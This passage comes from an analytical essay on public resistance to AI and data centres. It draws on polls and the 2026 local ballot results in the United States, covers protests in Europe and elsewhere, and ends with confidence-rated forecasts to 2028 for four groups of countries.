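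Trust matters here because it affects whether people expect officials to fix the problem. Suppose a data centre would add $240 a year to a resident's electricity bills unless officials make its owner pay. She expects to lose $48 if she thinks there is an 80% chance that they will, and $192 if she thinks the chance is 20%. If she believes a campaign would succeed but would take up evenings she values at $100, it is worth joining only in the second case. Even then, she might leave the work to her neighbours, which is why organisers matter.

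Distrust can also discourage people from acting if they think nobody will listen. The sociologist William Gamson argued in *Power and Discontent* (1968) that people are most likely to mobilise when they distrust the authorities but believe they can influence what happens. A binding local vote suits such people because it lets them overrule officials they don't trust.

### The United States

The United States is the clearest case of a backlash, and its timing shows that concern alone explains little. The table uses figures from Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI*.

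| Year | All adults: more concerned than excited | All adults: more excited than concerned | Under 30: more concerned than excited |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 37% | 18% | 31% |
| 2022 | 38% | 15% | 29% |
| 2023 | 52% | 10% | 42% |
| 2024 | 51% | 11% | 39% |
| 2025 | 50% | 10% | 47% |
| 2026 | 52% | 9% | 55% |

General concern about AI can't explain the recent jump in Americans' opposition to nearby data centres. In Politico's *Poll* (2026), the share who opposed one within three miles of their home rose from 28% in January 2026 to 50% in October. Data centres were practically a non-issue as late as 2025, according to Reason's *It was a data center election after all* (2026). But almost all of the rise in general concern came between 2022 and 2023, and concern was only 2 points higher in 2026 than in 2025.

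The four conditions explain it better. People could see the cost in their electricity bills, and the share of Americans who were very or extremely concerned about AI's environmental impact rose from 41% to 53% in a year (Ramakrishnan and Sanders, 2026, *One issue where Republicans and Democrats are unified before the midterms*). Organisers were already active, as Black environmental campaigners had been fighting such projects for years (Mahoney, 2026, *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects*). Opponents could also act through zoning decisions and local ballots. Spotlight PA (2026) reports that at least 75 projects, worth roughly $130 billion, stalled or failed in the first three months of 2026.

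On 3 November 2026, voters in 10 states decided 41 local measures on restricting data centres, according to a CNBC count quoted in Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026). Lundry (2026) counts 47 in *Data Center Doldrums*, probably because he uses a broader definition. Supporters of restrictions won 46 of the 47, with 73% of about 260,000 votes.

These towns seem fairly typical, even though campaigners are most likely to get a measure onto the ballot where opposition is already strong. In NBC's national exit poll, 76% of voters opposed a data centre in their own community.

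Some of the anger was directed at officials. About 80% of voters in Wilmington, Ohio, voted to overturn the council's rezoning of about 546 acres for a data centre, even though the developer's deal had reportedly collapsed over the summer. In a national survey by TrueDot.ai that Lundry describes, 28% said politicians not listening had affected their vote, compared with 23% who cited the data centres themselves. This fits the idea that people resist when they don't expect officials to protect them, though it concerns trust in officials generally, not just trust in them to regulate AI.

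### How much of the vote was about AI

Two polls asked Americans what they had against data centres. The UMass Poll's *Just 1 in 9 Americans Support AI Data Center Construction* (2026) let people answer in their own words, while TrueDot asked what worried them. The table shows the leading answers.

| Concern | UMass Poll | TrueDot, from Lundry |
|---|---|---|
| Environment and natural resources | 28% | 13% (water use) |
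| Land use and local disruption | 15% | Not among the leading answers |
| Electricity bills and other costs | 10% | 23% |
| Strain on the power grid | Not among the leading answers | 15% |
| AI or the AI industry | 13% | 15% |

OpenAI paid for the TrueDot survey and might prefer a finding that AI isn't the problem, but the university's poll found much the same. In both, AI makes up about a fifth of the leading answers (13 ÷ 66 and 15 ÷ 66). If a fifth of those who voted for restrictions did so mainly because of AI, and all of them had voted the other way, restrictions would still have won about 58% of the vote (0.73 × 0.8).

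People also object more to data centres near their homes. In a New Jersey poll that Lundry cites, 40% opposed data centres nationally, 52% in New Jersey and 65% in their own town. Location would matter less if AI were the main objection, because a data centre 1,000 miles away can run the same AI as one down the road. At least 25 of those 65 points therefore seem to reflect location.

People who want AI development to continue often object to having data centres near their homes too. Political Wire's *Trump AI Data Center Push Faces Voter Backlash* (2026) cites a CNBC poll of supporters of Donald Trump's MAGA movement. Nearly 55% wanted companies to keep developing advanced AI while Congress works on rules, but only 29% would support a data centre within 10 miles of their home.

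AI may matter more than these answers suggest, since "water" may be an easier reason to give than a vague unease about technology. Axios' *Data centers become the face of AI backlash* (2026) reports polling by a consultancy that advises AI companies. Few opponents in it lived near a data centre, so most had not experienced the noise or the bills themselves. Bishop (2026), in *Behind the data center backlash, anxiety about AI*, found that opponents across New England said they didn't trust the AI industry. *The American People Really Hate Data Centers* argues that dislike of AI, technology companies and big money is the main cause. But it also notes that power lines poll almost as badly as coal plants, which suggests that many people object to any large construction.

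A University of Virginia experiment offers a better test. *The Data Center Backlash is Not About Data Centers* (Cole, 2026) reports that researchers randomly assigned 809 American adults to judge a data centre, a warehouse, a nuclear power plant or a landfill within 10 miles of their home. People opposed the data centre more than the nuclear plant. They expected it to benefit their town less than any other facility, although they thought it would help the country almost as much as a nuclear plant. They also considered data-centre developers the most willing to break promises or harm a community.

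The result supports both explanations, that people distrust the companies involved and that they expect to pay for something that benefits others. The four facilities differ in too many ways for researchers to isolate AI's role. They could do so by describing the same building, with the same jobs and electricity use, as being used for either AI or hospital records.

The November votes were therefore mostly about local costs and who should bear them, though opposition to AI itself was a real but smaller motive. Distrust connects the two motives, because residents who trust neither the company nor the council have little reason to believe that someone else will pay.

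### Resistance elsewhere

Resistance has also reached countries with more trust than the United States. On 6 and 7 November 2026, the "Stop Dirty Data Centres" campaign held protests across Europe. According to Bloomberg's *AI Backlash Spreads Across Europe With Data Center Protests* (2026), about 2,000 people marched in Dublin and 1,300 gathered in Helsinki, with smaller demonstrations in other Finnish towns. Xinhua's *Europe faces growing backlash against data centers amid resource concerns* (2026) reports that police arrested more than 200 people after protesters entered a Microsoft construction site in Amsterdam. In Warsaw, residents of nearby Piaseczno collected signatures for a pause in permits.

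Resistance evidently does not require low trust, since most Finns trust their civil service and most Dutch people trust their country to regulate AI. The visible burden of data centres may matter more. Xinhua notes that they used 23% of Ireland's metered electricity in 2025, up from 5% in 2015. People in trusting countries may also protest because they expect the government to listen.

Resistance in Latin America has centred on land and water, so it doesn't necessarily reflect a dislike of AI. In Brazil, members of the Anacé people protested in 2025 against a data centre planned for TikTok in the state of Ceará. In 2024, a Chilean environmental court partly withdrew the permit for a Google data centre because the company's assessment had not properly considered how climate change would affect water supplies.

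People who are fairly relaxed about AI may still resist particular uses, as in South Korea. AI textbooks reached Korean schools in March 2025, but teachers and parents complained, and parliament removed their official textbook status that August. In January 2026, Hyundai's union said it would not allow humanoid robots into the company's factories unless the union agreed.

Strikes over AI have mostly involved workers who can identify a direct threat and already have a union. American video-game performers struck from July 2024 to mid-2025, largely over companies' use of AI to copy voices and movements. TikTok moderators in Berlin struck in July 2025 over plans to replace them with AI and outside contractors. Groups with a clear legal claim can also go to court. In November 2025, the German music-rights society GEMA won a case in Munich against OpenAI over song lyrics.

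Parties have started to divide over AI too, though not always along the usual lines. The Economics Observatory notes that the senators Bernie Sanders, Edward Markey and Elizabeth Warren pushed for a pause in building AI data centres, and that Warren and the right-wing strategist Steve Bannon were among those who opposed stopping American states from regulating AI. In Britain, both Labour and Conservative governments have courted AI companies, but the Green Party is more cautious. Xinhua reports that representatives of opposition parties joined the Dublin march.

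So resistance has not clearly followed low trust across countries. The comparison is rough, because small protests in Greece or Nigeria may never reach the international press, and places with few data centres have less to protest about. Trust and resistance match more closely within the United States. Republicans trusted their country to regulate AI more than Democrats did in 2025, and in the CBS exit poll that Lundry cites, 62% of Republicans and 87% of Democrats opposed a local data centre. But most Republicans were still opposed, and the difference between the parties may simply come from Republicans following President Trump, who praises data centres.

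### How stable enthusiasm is

Opinion in Ipsos's polls has been fairly stable since 2023, but that may not last. Americans' concern about AI rose by just 1 point between 2021 and 2022, then jumped by 14 points the next year.

Enthusiasm for AI can fade, as it has among young Americans. In 2021, 25% of adults under 30 were mainly excited about AI, more than in any other age group. By 2026 only 11% were, and the share who were mainly concerned had risen by 16 percentage points in two years. Their growing fear for jobs may be part of the reason, but the timing alone can't prove it.

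Ipsos found that many people feel both excited and nervous about AI. In South Korea, 61% of people felt equally concerned and excited in 2025, while 16% were mainly concerned. If a third of that 61% became mainly concerned, the mainly concerned share would rise to about 36%, close to the level in France, even if nobody who was mainly excited changed their mind.

### Four groups of countries

The judgements in this table cover the period to the end of 2028. High confidence means a chance of at least 80%, medium means about two in three, and low means slightly better than even.

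| Group | Judgement | Confidence | What would change it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concerned and distrustful: United States | Local resistance to data centres continues | High | Opposition falls sharply where owners pay the full cost of their power |
| Concerned and distrustful: Greece, Italy, Britain | A major party or union federation in at least one of them campaigns nationally against AI | Low | AI stays out of strikes and election campaigns despite well-publicised job cuts |
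| Concerned but trusting: Australia, Canada, the Netherlands | Resistance stays limited to particular projects and uses | Medium | A scandal shows that regulators ignored serious harm from AI |
| Enthusiastic and trusting: India, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore | No national backlash | Medium | Graduate unemployment rises, employers cite AI, and concern among young people jumps |
| Enthusiastic under authoritarian rule: China, Vietnam, Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates | No open national movement against AI | High | Strikes over AI spread between cities or industries |
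| The same four countries | Most people sincerely favour AI | Low | List experiments find many more critics than direct questions do |

**Concerned and distrustful.** All four conditions for resistance exist in the United States, and officials can't easily remove them. Fortune (2026) reports that developers have sued local governments in Michigan and North Carolina over zoning decisions, and that West Virginia has reduced local powers over data centres. Limiting local control doesn't remove the costs to residents, so opponents may turn to state elections instead. Removing those costs would be a better way to reduce resistance. Tom's Hardware's *Polls reveal local utility hikes and noise drive US data center protests* notes that Oregon requires large data centres to pay their own share of electricity costs. The state's largest power company has raised data centres' bills by 30%. If opposition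 falls in Oregon but not in similar states, that would be good evidence that people were objecting mainly to bills.

New York is another test case. Its governor signed the first statewide pause on permits for new large data centres to give regulators up to a year to write stronger rules, according to the Atlantic Council. People who expected officials to do nothing may become less hostile, or they may take the pause as confirmation that data centres are harmful.

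Concern about AI is high in Greece and Italy, trust in government is low, and unions can call general strikes. Concern is lower in Britain, but many people there also distrust the government. In all three countries, AI does not yet seem to have caused a harm that much of the public can see and blame on someone. Large redundancies at a bank or government department that openly cited AI as the reason could be such a harm.

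**Concerned but trusting.** Australians and Canadians are about as worried about AI as Greeks, but most trust their country to regulate it. They therefore have more reason than Greeks to complain to a regulator before protesting. The Amsterdam arrests show that a committed minority can still act when the wider public is trusting. A broader movement would probably need trusting people to conclude that the regulator had failed them. Concern in Australia is already rising.

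**Enthusiastic and trusting countries.** James Davies argued in *Toward a Theory of Revolution* (1962) that unrest is most likely when a period of improvement ends suddenly, because people's expectations keep rising after their circumstances stop improving. A milder version of this could happen in countries where young people are studying for office jobs and expect AI to raise the pay. If AI makes those jobs scarcer instead, people who trusted the government to manage AI may feel more let down than people who never expected much.

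India had a small preview of a backlash in 2025, when unions protested after its largest IT company, Tata Consultancy Services, announced about 12,000 job cuts. The company blamed mismatched skills rather than AI, which made it harder to use the cuts to campaign against the technology. Singapore's government can respond early through its subsidised retraining. Indonesia and Malaysia are harder to judge because online polls miss many of the people who would be slowest to benefit from AI.

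Where people are enthusiastic about AI under authoritarian rule, governments that restrict unions, courts, the press and protests can prevent resistance without removing its causes. The economist Timur Kuran showed in *Private Truths, Public Lies* (1995) how people who hide their views can make a system look more secure than it is. Each critic stays quiet because the others do, so a small event can lead many to speak out at once. In China, protests against Covid restrictions spread across several cities in November 2022, and the government dropped most of the restrictions within weeks.

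A small complaint in these countries is therefore more informative than a protest of the same size in Ireland. In 2024, for example, taxi drivers in Wuhan, China, complained to the authorities that driverless cabs were taking their work. One such dispute is weak evidence of national opinion, but similar disputes in many cities would be a reason to doubt favourable polls.

### The case against a broad backlash

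There may be no broad backlash. The Economics Observatory notes that people have taken up AI years faster than they took up personal computers or the internet. In the Ipsos poll, 62% of workers said AI had saved them time in the past year. People rarely campaign to ban a tool they use every day. Data-centre disputes might then fade as companies pay for their own power or build elsewhere. Clark and Halsey (2026) argue in *AI Data Centers Are Not Popular, But Does It Matter?* that old power grids and slow connections threaten construction far more than public opposition does.

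Most people also rank AI low among political issues. Just 3% of voters in the TrueDot survey called data centres the most important issue in their vote, which put them 14th of 15 issues. Even in NBC's exit poll, where 56% called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor, more people said the same of government corruption (90%) and the cost of living (89%).

Another TrueDot experiment suggests that such questions exaggerate AI's importance. When the pollster asked half of its sample how much candidates' positions on data centres had influenced their vote, 57% said "a lot" or "some". The other half was first asked whether those positions had mattered at all, and only 33% said they had.

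It is also unclear whether data centres changed the midterm results. Talking Points Memo's *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* (2026) argues that Republicans' ties to an unpopular industry may have hurt them. But Reason notes that Democrats who featured data centres in their advertising tended to do worse than those who didn't, perhaps because Republican candidates had turned against data centres too.

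AI may be a higher priority in other countries. In *AI becomes a top global concern*, Zhang and Johnson describe a poll of more than 18,000 people in 15 countries. Just over a third ranked AI among their top concerns for the next five years, ahead of immigration and energy security. This doesn't conflict much with the American 3%, because someone can list AI among several long-term concerns without letting it decide their vote.

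Resistance to AI can still be effective even if most voters consider the issue a low priority. Genetically modified food was never the main issue for most European voters, but British supermarkets removed it from their own products around 1999, and the European Union approved no new modified crops for several years. A committed minority was enough because most shoppers saw little benefit in the food and didn't object to losing it. AI has many more satisfied users, who would object to losing it. But AI is already widely used in the United States, which also has the strongest resistance to data centers, so growing use alone won't prevent a backlash.

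Continued local disputes therefore seem more likely than a broad movement against AI in most rich democracies by the end of 2028 (medium confidence). That judgement would change if AI became one of the top three issues in regular polls in several countries, or if unions in different industries began to strike over it together. Falling use among young people would be an even stronger warning, because it would mean some of AI's most frequent users no longer thought it worth defending.
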